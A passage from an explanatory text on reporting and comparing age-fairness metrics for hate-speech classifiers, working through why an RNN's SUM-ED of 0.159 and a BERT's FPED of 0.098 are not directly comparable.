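3. **The decision rule:** the threshold or prompt, and the number and treatment of refusals in each group.
4. **The test and the model:** the exact test texts, the model version, the training settings and the results for each random seed.

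Computing score-based measures such as AUC also requires the individual scores. The best solution is to publish the score and decision for every test text, so that others can compare two models on the same texts and examine combinations of attributes. Huang and colleagues replaced the tweet and user IDs in their corpus with scrambled codes, so researchers could attach predictions to those codes without naming anyone.

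### Judging two reported scores

Huang and colleagues report an age unfairness score of 0.159 for their RNN on English tweets, and Lin and colleagues report 0.098 for their BERT. BERT's score is 38% lower, which at first sight suggests that it treats younger and older authors more equally than the RNN does.

But the RNN's 0.159 is a SUM-ED, which includes missed hate speech, unlike the FPED of 0.098. The RNN's FPED is 0.118, so two thirds of the apparent difference comes from using different measures.

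The remaining difference is 0.020. The AUCs are 0.938 and 0.932, so neither classifier looks fair merely because it classifies poorly. Both studies use the same corpus and seemingly the same age groups, but they may use different test tweets and treat missing labels differently. The standard error of the difference is roughly 0.01, and random variation in training adds further uncertainty.

The two classifiers have similar age gaps in false positives, with weak evidence that BERT's is smaller. Lin and colleagues don't report false negatives, so their results can't show whether BERT misses hate speech more evenly across the two age groups.
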